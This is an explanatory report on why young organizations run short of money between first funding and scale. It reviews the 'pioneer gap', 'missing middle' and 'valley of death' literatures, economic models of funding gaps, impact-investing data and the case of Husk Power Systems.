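# The pioneer gap, the missing middle and the valley of death: why young organizations run short of money between first funding and scale, and what this implies for AI safety organizations

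## What do "pioneer gap", "missing middle" and "valley of death" mean?

"Pioneer gap", "missing middle" and "valley of death" are names for a shortage of money that young organizations may face after a first grant, pilot or prototype has succeeded and before their income is large and regular. This report calls that period the middle stage. Husk Power Systems, a company that makes electricity from rice husks in the Indian state of Bihar, faced this shortage by 2008. It had two working pilot plants and about 800 customers, but investors told its founders that the business was too young and too risky, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Writers on poverty, charity and technology have each described problems in the middle stage, mostly without referring to one another, and the problems are not all the same.

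### Where the terms come from

The term "pioneer gap" comes from *From Blueprint to Scale* (Koh, Karamchandani and Katz, 2012), a report that the consulting firm Monitor Group published with Acumen, a fund that invests in businesses serving the poor. It means the shortage of investment for firms that test new, unproven business models with poor customers. This definition excludes charities, as well as firms in poor countries that copy a business already known to make money.

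"Missing middle" is harder to attribute to one author. Development economists were using it well before the pioneer gap had a name, and they use it in two ways. One refers to firms, where a poor country has many tiny businesses and some large ones, but fewer mid-sized ones than it should have. The other refers to finance, where a business needs more than a microfinance lender will provide but less than the smallest amount a bank or investment fund will provide. Either gap could exist without the other, since mid-sized firms might be rare for reasons unrelated to credit.

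A different article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, on why charities stay small, uses a similar term, "social capital chasm", for the gap between US nonprofits with modest budgets and the $10 million a year that it treats as full scale. "Social capital" here means money for social purposes, not the networks of trust that sociologists use the term for.

"Valley of death" is a term from technology policy. It seems to go back at least to 1991, when Mohawk Research Corporation used it in a primer on innovation for the US Department of Energy. There it meant a period of negative cash flow, from the start of product development until sales brought in a profit. The term spread after 1998, when the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives used it in a report on science policy. The report's chapter on industry, *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*, placed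 the valley between basic research, which the federal government pays for, and the applied research and development that companies pay for. Vernon Ehlers, the physicist and congressman who oversaw the report, popularized a drawing of the valley with high ground on both sides.

Later writers placed the valley of death at different stages, so two people can agree that it exists but mean different things. *Between Invention and Innovation* (Branscomb and Auerswald, 2002), a study for the US Department of Commerce, puts it between an invention that works in the laboratory and a business case that an investor can check. *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts it later, between a finished prototype and its use by customers or the government.

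### Grants, loans and shares

Young organizations can raise outside money through grants, loans or equity. A grant is money given for a purpose, which the recipient does not repay and gives up no ownership to get. A loan must be repaid with interest whether or not the venture succeeds. The lender earns no more if the venture does very well, so lenders prefer borrowers with steady income or property to pledge. Equity is a share of ownership. The holder has no right to get the money back, and gains only if the firm pays out profits or someone later buys the share for more than the holder paid.

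Venture capital is equity for young firms that might grow very fast. Venture capital funds pool money from outside investors, spread it over many firms and count on a few large successes to pay for the failures. They also have to sell their shares in time to return the investors' money, typically after five to seven years, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Husk. Angel investors, wealthy people who invest their own money, often come in earlier.

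Impact investing is investment that seeks a social benefit along with a financial return. The same article points out that the broadest definitions include shopping malls and aluminum factories in developing countries. A large total for impact investing is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a firm like Husk could hope to get.

Foundations are organizations that give grants, usually from money that a family or company has set aside. The grants don't have to be repaid, but they usually come with conditions. *A Model for Promoting Systems-Change Philanthropy* describes most grants as small, restricted and only one to two years long. Recipients may spend a restricted grant only on what the funder has specified, such as a named program.

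A nonprofit may take in more than it spends, but unlike a company, it must by law put the surplus back into its work rather than distribute it to owners. It therefore has no shares to sell to investors who want a stake in its future growth. When its first grants run out, it can look for more gifts, borrow, seek government contracts or charge for its services. A company can do all of these, and some companies, including Husk, do take grants, but a company can also sell shares.

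### The stages side by side

Each tradition divides a venture's life into stages, but they define the stages differently. For social enterprises, the stages depend on what the firm has learned and built. Founders draw up a plan (blueprint), run market trials until they know whether customers will pay enough to keep the business alive (validate), strengthen their management and build up demand and distribution (prepare), and then grow (scale). The article on the social capital chasm sorts nonprofits by annual budget. The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), which Congress created in 1982, defines stages by what a federal award pays for. Venture capitalists define them by rounds of share sales. A seed round pays for proving a concept, Series A usually pays for turning an early product into a business, and Series B usually pays for expanding it.

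| What the venture is doing | Social enterprise | US nonprofit, by annual budget | SBIR | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out an idea | Blueprint | Start-up: under $500,000 | Phase I: is it feasible? | Seed |
| Testing it | Validate | Proof of concept: $500,000 to $2 million | Phase II: prototype | Seed |
| Getting ready to grow | Prepare | Early scaling: $2 million to $5 million; breakout scaling: $5 million to $10 million | Between Phases II and III | Series A |
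| Growing | Scale | Full scale: $10 million or more | Phase III: sales to the market or the government, without SBIR money | Series B and later |

The entries in each row match only roughly. A charity can have a budget of $6 million and no evidence that its program works, or good evidence and a budget of $300,000. Financing rounds are also a poor guide to progress. At a workshop that Branscomb and Auerswald held in 2001, John Taylor of the National Venture Capital Association called stage definitions "almost meaningless", because internet companies had recently raised early rounds of $25 million or $30 million and spent much of it on advertising. Corporate research managers objected to the sequence of steps in Branscomb and Auerswald's study, saying that real projects loop back and run in parallel. A shortage at "Series A" is therefore no evidence of a shortage for charities with budgets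 of $5 million, even though the two share a row.

### Low survival, scarce money and funding gaps

All three metaphors combine claims that need different evidence. The claim that few ventures get through the middle stage is the easiest to check but the least informative. A pilot tests an idea that may be wrong, and one that exposes a bad idea is useful even if it goes no further. In AFCEA's *Valley of Death Phase Is Necessary*, an article from an association for military communications and electronics, venture capitalists describe weeding out less promising technologies as necessary. They are hardly neutral, since they do the weeding out themselves, but growing every pilot into a large organization would waste a great deal of money.

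Branscomb and Auerswald disliked the term "valley of death" for a related reason. It suggests barren land, but they saw a crowded and competitive place. They proposed a "Darwinian Sea" instead, where big and little fish contend and the agile and persistent survive. That image also has a flaw, because it makes it easy to assume that failed ventures deserved to fail. Branscomb and Auerswald did not believe this, and concluded that markets do not allocate risk capital efficiently to early technology ventures.

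A different claim is that money is scarce at the middle stage. This too can be true without anything having gone wrong, because if few projects at that stage are worth their cost, little money should go to them. Scarcity can also arise because investors and good projects don't find each other. Jeffrey Sohl, who studies angel investors at the University of New Hampshire, told one of the workshops that investors had capital but could not find enough good projects to fund, a problem he called an "information gap". Branscomb and Auerswald observed that this looks exactly like a lack of money to an inventor who cannot find those investors. But more money would do little to solve it, and better ways of judging projects and introducing people would probably help more. Branscomb and Auerswald also cautioned that the workshops took place early in 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, and that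 investors may have felt they had less money to invest a year later.

There is a funding gap if worthwhile ventures fail for lack of money more often at the middle stage than before or after it. Only such a gap gives funders a reason to step in. In testimony to the US Senate, Wessner (2005) called it a myth that "if it is a good idea, the market will fund it". He argued that investors know too little about new ideas, so small firms struggle to raise money.

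Whether a project is "worthwhile" depends on which benefits are counted. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article accepts that turning Husk down at the start made sense for an investor who cared only about returns. Such an investor made no mistake that better information would correct. The article objects that the decision made no sense for someone who also counted the benefit to villagers without electricity. Philanthropists and governments ought to count that benefit, so for them a project can be well worth its cost even if it is a bad investment.

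Showing that a gap exists does not show who should fill it. The House committee thought the valley of death was real and widening, but *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise* argues against bridging it with direct federal funding. The committee reasoned that such funding would take money from basic research that nobody else would replace, and that the gap was too large for the government to fill anyway. It preferred a permanent tax credit for research, tax rules that favor investment in new companies, and partnerships between universities and industry.

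### What would show a funding gap

The strictest test comes from Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007), in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, another study for the Department of Commerce. A valley has high ground on either side, so anyone who claims to have found one must show that projects get money more readily both earlier and later. Most explanations fail this test. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private firms will spend too little on research, because it is risky and because the firm that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. But that argument applies at every stage, and most of all to basic research, so it doesn't explain why funding would dip in the middle.

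Suppose 100 projects are worth their cost at each of the pilot, middle and growth stages. If 70 pilots, 30 middle-stage projects and 70 growth-stage projects get funded, there is a gap in the middle. If 30 get funded at each stage, the whole field is short of money, and funders have no special reason to favor the middle stage. If 70, 50 and 30 get funded, the shortage worsens at each stage, and projects that a funder supports through the middle stage may still fail later.

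Nobody has such a list, because nobody can tell in advance which projects are worth their cost. Total spending is a weak substitute. Branscomb and Auerswald tried to estimate how much the United States spent on the step between invention and innovation, and their high estimate was about six times their low one, depending on what they counted. Even an exact figure would not show how many good projects went unfunded.

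Researchers need to compare similar projects that did and did not get the money. Comparing all winners with all losers is misleading because funders try to pick the stronger applicants, who might have done better anyway. Regression discontinuity instead compares applicants just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it, who should be nearly alike except for the award. If those just below do much worse, the award made a difference and they failed to find an equal substitute elsewhere. If they do just as well, they either found other money or did not need it. The method covers only applicants near the cut-off, and even a grant that helps a venture survive may cost more than the venture is worth.

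The comparison then has to be repeated at neighboring stages. If a dollar does as much good for pilots as for organizations in the middle, both are short of money, and a fund reserved for the middle has no advantage over one open to all. If early funders pay for more pilots than anyone will later support, part of the remedy may be to pay for fewer pilots. Ford and colleagues raise this possibility for government research money, where shifting some of a fixed budget from early to intermediate projects might do more good than keeping the current split.

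## Why would money run short at one stage and not before or after it?

Economists have given at least six reasons why good projects might go unfunded, but not all of them explain a shortage that is worse at the middle stage than before or after it. A made-up project makes the reasons easier to compare.

Suppose a team wants to test an idea. The test costs $0.5 million and succeeds 30% of the time. If it succeeds, the middle stage is building the product, which costs another $3 million and succeeds 50% of the time. A finished product is worth $10 million, counting the benefit to everyone. If either step fails, the project is worth nothing.

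A sensible funder works backward from the end. Building has a 50% chance of yielding $10 million, so its expected value is $5 million, which is $2 million more than it costs. The test has a 30% chance of leading to the building stage, with its expected gain of $2 million, so the test is worth $0.6 million, which is $0.1 million more than it costs. The project is therefore barely worth starting, but it becomes a very good investment if the test succeeds.

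Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that most new ventures fail completely and a few succeed enormously. Paying in steps matters because it lets a funder find the failures before spending much on them. A funder who handed over all $3.5 million at the start, and could not get any back after a failed test, would lose $2 million on average.

Working backward also makes a valley harder to explain. Whatever makes building less attractive makes the test less attractive too, because the only reason to pay for the test is the chance to build. Ford and colleagues showed this by simulating 1,000 projects. When they raised the cost of money at the middle stage alone, profit-seeking investors started 327 projects instead of 342. But every project that passed the first stage and was still worth continuing got its money at the middle stage. The shortage appeared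 at the first stage, because investors who foresaw trouble later didn't start.

### Investors who know less than founders

Founders usually know more about their project than the people they ask for money. Hall explains in *The Financing of Innovative Firms* that this raises the cost of outside money in two ways. One is adverse selection, where investors can't tell good projects from bad ones and offer everyone terms that suit the bad ones better. The other is moral hazard, where founders, once they have the money, can use it in ways investors can't see.

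Suppose 100 teams run the test, and 30 succeed. If investors can see which ones, they will pay for all 30 to build. If all 100 teams can make a believable claim of success, an investor who backs one of them has only a 15% chance of a $10 million product and loses $1.5 million on average. Nobody invests, so the 30 good projects go unfunded too. Investors can avoid this even with imperfect information, because building breaks even if 60% of the claimed successes are real. That leaves room for up to 20 of the 70 failures to pass as successes.

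This explanation does fit the middle stage. Before the test, the founders don't know whether the idea works either, so they have little to hide. Once the product is selling, investors can look at the accounts. In between, the founders have seen a result that outsiders may find hard to check. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), a study of research grants to energy startups, describes the problem as a Catch-22 in which investors want proof of a venture's potential, but the venture needs money to produce that proof.

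The same ignorance can also lead to too much funding. *Funding Gaps*, a symposium on government policies to fill funding gaps, describes their foundations as highly controversial and covers over-lending as one implication of asymmetric information. If only 10 of the 70 failures can pass as successes, 40 teams ask for money and 30 of them deserve it. Investors come out ahead on average, so they fund all 40 and waste $30 million on ten products that had already failed their tests. Whether there is too little funding or too much depends on how many failures can pass as successes, and that number can't be derived from theory.

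Moral hazard is a different problem. Ford and colleagues describe a founder who buys some things investors can observe, such as equipment, and others they can't, and who might divert the money meant for the things they can't observe. Investors charge for that risk, which makes outside money more expensive than the founder's own. Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, considers a founder who learns that the project has failed but hides it because running a company has its own rewards. In the example, a team that hid a failed test would take $3 million and deliver nothing. Venture capitalists limit the waste by paying in small installments, but this forces the firm to keep raising money.

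*The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (Hall and Lerner, 2009) surveys the evidence and concludes that small and new innovative firms face high costs of capital, which venture capital only partly relieves. The evidence for large firms is mixed. This supports the idea that outside money is expensive for firms with little cash of their own. But the comparison is between small and large firms, and a small firm may be at any stage before growth, so it doesn't explain why money would run short at one particular stage.

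A sharper test is to ask why a grant helps a firm raise private money. Howell separates three possible reasons, and each has an observation that would count against it:

- There may be a certification effect, in which investors read the award as a sign of quality. Rational investors would do so only if officials can pick good firms, so this explanation is in trouble if the officials' rankings of applicants do not predict which firms do well.
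- The money may help simply because the founder has to raise less and can keep a larger share of the company, which Howell calls a valuation effect. In standard models each extra dollar of outside money costs more than the last, so a big second grant should help more per dollar than a small first one. If it doesn't, valuation is probably not the main reason.
- The firm may spend the grant on a prototype and show investors that it works. This would look doubtful if the grants paid for no useful research, or if they helped firms with a proven technology as much as firms without one.

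Her own data favored prototyping. If a clear test result made no difference to a firm's chances of raising money, adverse selection would be unlikely to explain the shortage.

### Benefits that investors cannot capture

So far we have assumed that the investor collects the full $10 million. In practice, some of that value goes to customers, competitors who copy the idea, or people who never pay. Appropriability, *s*, is the share of a project's total value that its investor can capture as financial return.

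An investor who arrives after a successful test expects to receive half of *s* × $10 million and has to pay $3 million, so building is profitable if *s* is above 60%. An investor who arrives before the test has a 30% chance of making that profit and must also cover the $0.5 million for the test:

0.3 × (5*s* − 3) − 0.5 > 0

This requires *s* to be above about 93%. The early investor needs a larger share because the few successes have to pay for all the failed tests.

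Suppose *s* is 80%. Building would bring an investor an average profit of $1 million, but an investor who also had to pay for the test would lose $0.2 million on average, so nobody starts. A grant covering the test, or even a bit less than half of its cost, would change that, and each successful test would be followed by $3 million of private money. This is probably the best theoretical case for small early grants.

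It is also the reverse of a valley, because when *s* is between 60% and 93%, money is short for tests and available for building. When *s* is below 60%, private investors fund neither. Low appropriability should therefore cause a shortage that is worst at the start, as Arrow thought, and eases with each stage a project survives. If firms with strong patents and paying customers found it just as hard to raise money at the middle stage as firms whose benefits mostly go to other people, appropriability would not be the cause.

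For a charity that gives its product away, *s* is zero, so donors have to pay for the building as well as the test.

### The cost of investigating a project

Before giving money, a careful funder reads the plans, talks to people who know the team and perhaps visits. This costs nearly as much for a small project as for a large one. If an investigation costs $50,000, it adds 17% to the cost of a $300,000 grant and 1% to the cost of a $5 million one. The funder also pays to investigate the projects it turns down.

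In the example, a $50,000 investigation uses up half of the project's expected gain of $100,000 at the outset. If the funder has to investigate two projects for each one it backs, nothing is left. At the building stage, the expected gain is $2 million, so the funder could investigate up to 40 projects for each one it backs. If the cost of investigation were the only factor, the smallest sums would be the hardest to raise, and those are usually the earliest.

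To explain a dip in the middle, we must also assume that funders don't investigate very small requests, which seems plausible. A relative, or a foundation with a short application form, may give $50,000 on trust, since a full investigation would cost as much as the grant. But $300,000 is a lot to give on trust, and still a small sum to justify a full investigation. If this is right, the shortage depends on the size of the request and has little to do with how far along the project is. A charity whose middle stage costs $300,000 would struggle to raise it, while the $3 million building stage in the example should be fine. If middle-stage projects that need several million dollars struggle just as much to raise money, or if middle-stage projects still struggle after someone else has investigated them and shared the results, something else must explain the shortage.

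For funders, staff time is often scarcer than money. Ford and colleagues quote the economist Josh Lerner, who wrote that a venture capitalist is typically responsible for no more than a dozen investments, because each needs close attention. So a partner in a large fund can't invest the money in small pieces.

Ford and colleagues also offer a model of where investors choose to specialize. They place the stages on a line, with basic research at 0, commercial production at 1 and the middle stage at some point *x* in between. An investor whose expertise lies elsewhere on the line understands the project less well and charges a premium that grows with the square of the distance. An investor who expects to pay for all three stages picks the position that keeps the total premium lowest:

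*l* = (*P*₁*xI*₂ + *P*₁*P*₂*I*₃) / (*I*₁ + *P*₁*I*₂ + *P*₁*P*₂*I*₃)

*I* is the sum needed at each stage, and *P* is the chance of success. The formula averages the three positions, weighting each by how much the investor expects to spend there. Since the last stage usually costs the most, investors choose positions near the commercial end.

If the government pays for the first stage, *I*₁ drops out of the formula and investors move further from the research end. Suppose the building stage is halfway along the line, a $20 million expansion round follows it, and the $10 million is what the product is worth once that round is paid for. An investor's best position is then 0.78. If a grant covers the test, the best position becomes 0.88 and the premium on building rises by more than four-fifths. Ford and colleagues concede that this effect occurs only if the grants replace private money. They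 also note that grants might create so many middle-stage projects that investors move back toward the middle.

An investor could also specialize in the middle stage, but that may be expensive. Middle-stage work often needs both scientific and commercial knowledge, and there may be no other expertise an investor could learn instead. The model therefore predicts less trouble in industries where this work is mostly scientific or mostly commercial, and where what an investor learns about one project helps with the next. Ford and colleagues proposed comparing industries in these ways but did not do so.

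### The risk that the next funder will be missing

The first funder pays for the test and relies on someone else to pay for the building. If the chance of finding that second funder is *q*, the test is worth 0.3 × *q* × $2 million, less its cost of $0.5 million. It breaks even when *q* is about 83%. At 70% it loses $80,000 on average, and the first funder should refuse even though the project hasn't changed.

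This is financing risk, the risk that a project won't find later funders when it needs them, even if it has done well. The risk grows with each additional funder the project needs. If it needs two, and each is 90% likely to appear, it has only an 81% chance of finding both. Parry finds that projects with long development times are especially hard to finance because they have to raise money more often.

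Why would anyone refuse to pay for building when it is worth $2 million? *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) compares a project to a series of coin flips that are each worth paying for. If an investor fears that nobody will pay for tomorrow's flip, today's is still a good bet, and tomorrow's investor will reason the same way, so the fear turns out to be mistaken. A forecast that funding will dry up can be correct only if it changes the payoff from investing now.

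They argue that the availability of other funding changes the price a buyer will offer. Suppose the owners plan to sell the finished product to a larger company. If other investors are keen, the owners can hold out for $10 million. If not, the buyer knows the owners are desperate and offers $5 million. Building the product then loses $0.5 million on average, so investors who expect a bad market are right to stay out, and by staying out they make the market bad. Very strong projects get money anyway and weak ones never do, while the projects in between get it only in good times.

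An investor with enough money for both rounds does not necessarily solve this problem. What she spent on the first round is gone by the second, so if building is a bad deal for other investors, it is a bad deal for her too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf calculate that an investor escapes the problem only with enough capital to fund the firm forever from the returns on that capital. For a firm that needs $5 million each period, that means $50 million at a 10% return.

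A binding promise of future money helps, since buyers then know that the firm can hold out. But unless the contract can distinguish a failed project from a bad market, the money also goes to failed projects. In the example, the promise turns an expected gain of $0.1 million into an expected loss of about $2 million, because 70% of the time the team spends $3 million on an idea that has failed its test. More experimental projects cost more to protect. If the test were 95% likely to succeed, the same promise would waste only $150,000 on average. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf contrast a coal plant, which investors can safely pay for in full at the start, with a new kind of biofuel plant, which must first be shown to work in a pilot.

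The theory of financing risk predicts that shortages will come and go with financial markets and hit experimental projects harder than routine ones. It also predicts that startups first funded in a boom will fail more often, but that those that succeed will have bigger successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found both patterns in a separate 2013 study. If booms merely led investors to back worse firms, there would be more failures without the bigger successes. A shortage that was just as bad in booms as in slumps would count against the theory.

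Parry estimates that about 40% of US startups that first received venture capital between 2005 and 2015 closed while still worth continuing, and that half of those would have reached a sale or a stock market listing with more money. Nobody observes why a startup closed, so Parry infers it from the size and timing of funding rounds, and his estimates depend on how good his model is. He also estimates that about 12% of startups that still have cash from their last round should already have shut down.

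Financing risk doesn't always cause shortages at the same stage, either. Parry finds that UK startups have particular trouble reaching late-stage rounds. In his simulation, moving 5% of British venture funding from early to late rounds leads fewer firms to start but 15% more to grow into independent companies.

### Projects that yield nothing until they are fully funded

Some projects, like a bridge, are useless until they are finished. If no single funder can pay for the whole project, each has to guess what the others will do. In 1998, the economist James Andreoni based a theory of charity fundraising on this problem, for campaigns that produce nothing unless donations reach a minimum.

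Suppose the $3 million for building has to come from ten donors giving $300,000 each, and that any smaller total achieves nothing. A donor who expects the other nine to give can turn a useless $2.7 million into a project worth $5 million on average, while one who expects nobody else to give would be wasting the money. Either expectation comes true if all ten donors hold it and act on it, so the same project might be fully funded or get nothing. Announcing a large first gift, known as seed money, makes full funding easier to reach. If someone has already given $2.7 million, the next donor knows that another $300,000 will complete the funding.

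List and Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this on 3,000 households during a university fundraising campaign. When they raised the announced seed money from 10% of the goal to 67%, contributions rose nearly sixfold. Promising to return the money if the campaign fell short also increased giving, as another theory had predicted. The seed money result alone doesn't prove that the threshold matters, because a big first gift might also persuade people that someone has checked the project. The refund result is harder to explain that way.

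However, a handful of foundations can consult each other more easily than households can. If three large funders can agree by phone, a threshold should cause them much less trouble than it causes thousands of small donors.

This mechanism can cause a shortage at the middle stage if only that stage needs a large minimum sum. In the example, one donor might cover the $0.5 million test, and the team might expand one town at a time once the product exists, but building the product has to be paid for all at once. A donor who foresees that shortage might not fund the test either, and then the test would run short too. The explanation doesn't apply where half the money would do about half the good, because there is then no threshold.

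### More successful tests than anyone will pay for

Ford and colleagues think most of these explanations miss the main cause. In their view, a valley appears only when someone pays for early work without asking whether later funders will want to continue it. They call this "noneconomic" activity, but don't mean it as a criticism. Governments do most of it, but Ford and colleagues also include universities and an inventor who runs up credit card debt on a hopeless technology. They kept this conclusion in the journal version, published with Thomas Beard in 2009.

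Ford and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 projects. They gave each project a random cost and chance of success at each stage, one value to society and a smaller one to investors. A planner who counted all the benefits would start 834 projects, while profit-seeking investors would start 342. The simulation then had the government pay for the first stage of all 834 and left the later stages to private investors. Of the projects that passed the first stage and were still worth continuing for society, investors paid for 72% at the second stage. At the stages before and after, all such projects were funded.

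The 72% comes from invented data and is not an estimate of any real funding rate. Although the subsidy created the valley, it also raised the number of finished innovations from 27 to 38, compared with 53 under the planner. A policy that creates a valley may therefore still be worth having.

In the two-stage example, this happens when *s* is below 60%. Suppose *s* is 50%, and a grant pays for the test, which succeeds. An investor would now have to spend $3 million for an expected return of $2.5 million, and so declines, even though the product would be worth $5 million on average to society.

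Early grants can also produce more successes than later funders can pay for, even when those funders are donors who don't want a return. Suppose a foundation pays for 100 tests at a cost of $50 million, and 30 succeed. Building all 30 would take $90 million, but the donors who fund that stage have only $45 million, so 15 get built. Those 15 are worth $30 million more than they cost to build, but the tests cost $50 million, so the whole effort loses $20 million. With 50 tests, about 15 would succeed, all of them would get built, and the effort would gain $5 million. It would break even at 60 tests, where 15 of 18 successes get built, the same 83% as before. If some successes are much better than others, extra tests are worth running because they give donors a choice, but the foundation would still benefit from finding out how much money those donors have.

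The claim that a valley can appear only this way is too strong, because Ford and colleagues assume that one investor pays at every stage, which rules out financing risk. In the example, a separate first funder should go ahead as long as at least 83% of successful tests find a second funder. Up to a sixth of successful tests could therefore go unfunded at the building stage, even if there is no subsidy and nobody has made a mistake.

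If this explanation is right, valleys should be deepest where early subsidies are largest. The pharmaceutical industry looks like a counterexample, because governments pay for a great deal of basic medical research, yet according to Ford and colleagues the industry is generally thought to have no valley. Perhaps patents let drug companies capture enough of the value to be willing to take over where the grants stop, as an investor would in the example when *s* is above 60%. A deep valley in a field where nobody subsidizes early work would be much stronger evidence against the explanation.

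### Where each explanation puts the shortage

| Mechanism | Where it predicts a shortage | What it takes to produce a dip in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Investors know less than founders | After founders learn a result that outsiders can't check | Many failures can pass for successes |
| Low appropriability | Mostly at the earliest stage | Someone else pays for the early stage, and investors capture too little to take over |
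| Fixed cost of investigation | Among the smallest sums, usually early | Funders give very small sums without investigating |
| Financing risk | At any stage that depends on a later round, especially for experimental projects | The market turns bad after the test has been paid for |
| Nothing below a threshold | Wherever a project needs a large minimum sum from several funders | Building has a threshold, while testing and growth do not |
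| Subsidized early stage | Just after the subsidy ends | Later funders have too little money, or capture too little of the value |

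## Is there a pioneer gap in impact investing?

Impact investors seem to avoid young firms that serve poor customers. It is much less certain that good firms fail as a result, because most of the research behind the term "pioneer gap" covers firms that eventually raised money.

### How scarce early money is

Koh and colleagues wrote *From Blueprint to Scale* after Monitor had studied more than 700 businesses in India and Africa whose customers or suppliers were poor. For the new report, a team spent three months studying companies in Acumen's portfolio, choosing those that grants had significantly affected. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *Closing the Pioneer Gap*, covered all 71 companies in the portfolio and added interviews with more than 60 investors, entrepreneurs, policymakers and donors. Three of its four authors had written the report. Acumen took part in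 both studies. It raises money from philanthropists to invest in such firms, so it had an interest in finding that they need philanthropy.

Monitor found that only six of 84 funds investing in Africa offered early-stage capital. Most of the nearly 30 impact investors interviewed preferred to wait until a firm had shown it could make money, and ideally until its market was ready for growth too. Money for the validate and prepare stages, which make up the middle stage in this report, therefore looks scarcer than money for growth. It may also be scarcer than money for ideas at the blueprint stage, where Koh and colleagues thought charitable funding was better established. But a count of funds doesn't show how much each could invest or how many worthwhile firms applied.

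The other well-known figure is that 67 of Acumen's 71 companies had received grants before they reached the scale stage. Such companies evidently seldom rely on private money alone, at least among those Acumen chose. We can't tell from this whether the grants made them investable, because the figure excludes the companies Acumen rejected. Acumen considered more than 5,000 companies in its first ten years and invested in 65. If about 94% of the rejected companies had also received grants, having a grant made no difference to a company's chances with Acumen. The figure is also evidence against the view that early money is missing altogether, because nearly all of these companies found some.

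Impact investment has since grown to $1.571 trillion in 2024, by the industry's broad definition. *Three Essays on Social Impact Venture Capital*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Isik, 2025), summarizes surveys by the Global Impact Investing Network, an industry association. In these surveys, mature private companies hold the largest share of the money, followed by early-stage companies, and 74% of impact investors aim for market returns.

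Figures for Africa show a sharper divide. *Transformative capital* (Gaye, Ponton and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 funds of under $100 million each that invest in sub-Saharan Africa with both gender and climate goals. Most of these funds use concessional capital, which is money or other support that governments and donors provide on easier terms than the market's. Ten funds for early-stage small and medium-sized businesses had together raised $8 million of this capital, 2% of the total, mostly as grants for designing and launching the funds. Eighteen funds that make loans had raised $261 million, and the venture capital funds had raised none.

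Donors and governments offer concessional money to absorb risk, but most of it went to funds that take less risk. Loan funds are larger than early-stage funds, but size doesn't explain the whole difference, because loan funds also got a larger share of their money from concessional sources (26% on average, compared with 13%). The sample is specialized, so the pattern may not hold for African investment in general. The figures also cover only money that reached funds, and some of it may not have reached firms.

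The shortage may also come and go, as the theory of financing risk predicts. A fundraising slump hit impact venture funds disproportionately hard, according to ImpactAlpha's *In impact fundraising drought, novel strategies and private credit stand out*.

### Why investors wait

The Stanford Social Innovation Review article gives two causes. One is a belief that anything using the tools of investment must earn a market return. The other is that most impact funds raise money from outside investors who expect returns of 10 to 15% a year or more, and the funds have only a few years to earn them.

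A fund that has to earn 10% a year for seven years must almost double its money. If half of its investments fail completely, the others must return nearly four times what the fund put into them. Firms that serve poor customers rarely do that well. Monitor looked at 50 such businesses in Africa and found net operating margins of 10 to 15% at best, and its research in India suggested that new businesses take more than a decade to reach a reasonable size. Acumen's companies were losing money on average, and Acumen expected to get back only slightly more than it had invested.

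The article mainly proposes creating funds that aim to return 5% a year or less. But a fund earning 5% a year would have to return about $1.41 for each dollar after seven years, well above what Acumen expected. Firms like those in Acumen's portfolio would probably need investors who are content just to get their money back, and those are mostly philanthropists and governments.

Acumen's history supports the explanation based on fund structure. It put 78% of its money into the blueprint and validate stages in its first three years, but only 39% in 2009–2011. Between those periods, it moved away from grants and started making some investments from a fund that had to return capital. The conditions on its money had changed, but its staff had presumably not come to believe that every investment must earn a market return.

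Low appropriability also deters investors, because other firms can copy a pioneer and take some of the value it creates. Grameen Bank, which pioneered small loans to poor borrowers in Bangladesh, took 17 years to break even. Equitas, an Indian lender founded about three decades later, broke even in one year. Grameen's example may have helped Equitas break even sooner, but an investor in Grameen would have earned nothing from that.

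### What happened to Husk Power

Husk's founders built their first plant in 2007 with their own savings, and their second with $97,500 won in three business plan competitions. After spending nearly $170,000 in all, they still couldn't find an investor willing to take the risk. In 2008 they met Simon Desjardins, who ran an energy program at the Shell Foundation, a charity that the oil company had set up. He asked what investors would need to see before they backed Husk, and the foundation tied its grants to those results.

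The first grant began in November 2008 and paid for three more plants, to test whether Husk could build them quickly and run them reliably. The next paid for another five, along with work on a new payment system and cheaper equipment. Later grants went to prepaid meters, safety, staff training and managers' salaries. Husk would receive the last installment only if it raised its next round of investment. The foundation gave $2.3 million in total. Acumen led the first investment round, in which Husk raised $1.65 million.

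Only about a fifth of the $2.3 million in grants seems to have come before the first investors did, so the grants as a whole don't appear to have led to the $1.65 million of investment. Koh and colleagues date the investment round to 2009. They place only $442,000 of the grants in the validate stage and the other $1.88 million in the prepare stage, from 2010 on. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article dates the first investment even earlier, to late 2008, with ten plants already in place. That can't be right if the grants that paid for eight of those plants started that November and ran until January 2010.

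Husk also received help other than money. Desjardins spent a third of his time working with the company in India, and the foundation helped to bring in investors. The Indian government also began to subsidize building plants in villages without electricity. We can't tell from a single case which kind of support mattered most, or whether Husk would have found an investor a year later without any of it.

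Husk survived, but its business changed. By 2012 it had 75 plants, which took about six months on average to break even on their running costs, with help from government subsidies. Its chief executive, Manoj Sinha, told Glinska in *Husk Power Systems Eyes IPO and Aims to Provide Clean Energy* that around 2015 the company realized that households getting electricity for the first time don't usually go on to use more of it. Husk added small businesses as customers and sold them machines on credit, so that a carpenter, for example, could buy a table saw and use more power. Its grids now combine solar panels and batteries, with diesel generators as a backup, according to the Dutch development bank FMO.

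Husk became profitable in 2023, about 15 years after it started. That October it raised $103 million to build at least 1,400 more mini-grids, seven times as many as it had, the World Economic Forum (2023) reported. Techpoint Africa's *Husk Power raises $103 million in Series D* reports that $43 million of this was equity and $60 million was debt, and most of the investors it names are public development-finance institutions. Husk still uses financing on easier terms than the market offers. In May 2025 its Nigerian subsidiary signed a financing deal with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business, which IFC's *Husk Minigrids* (2024) lists as blended finance.

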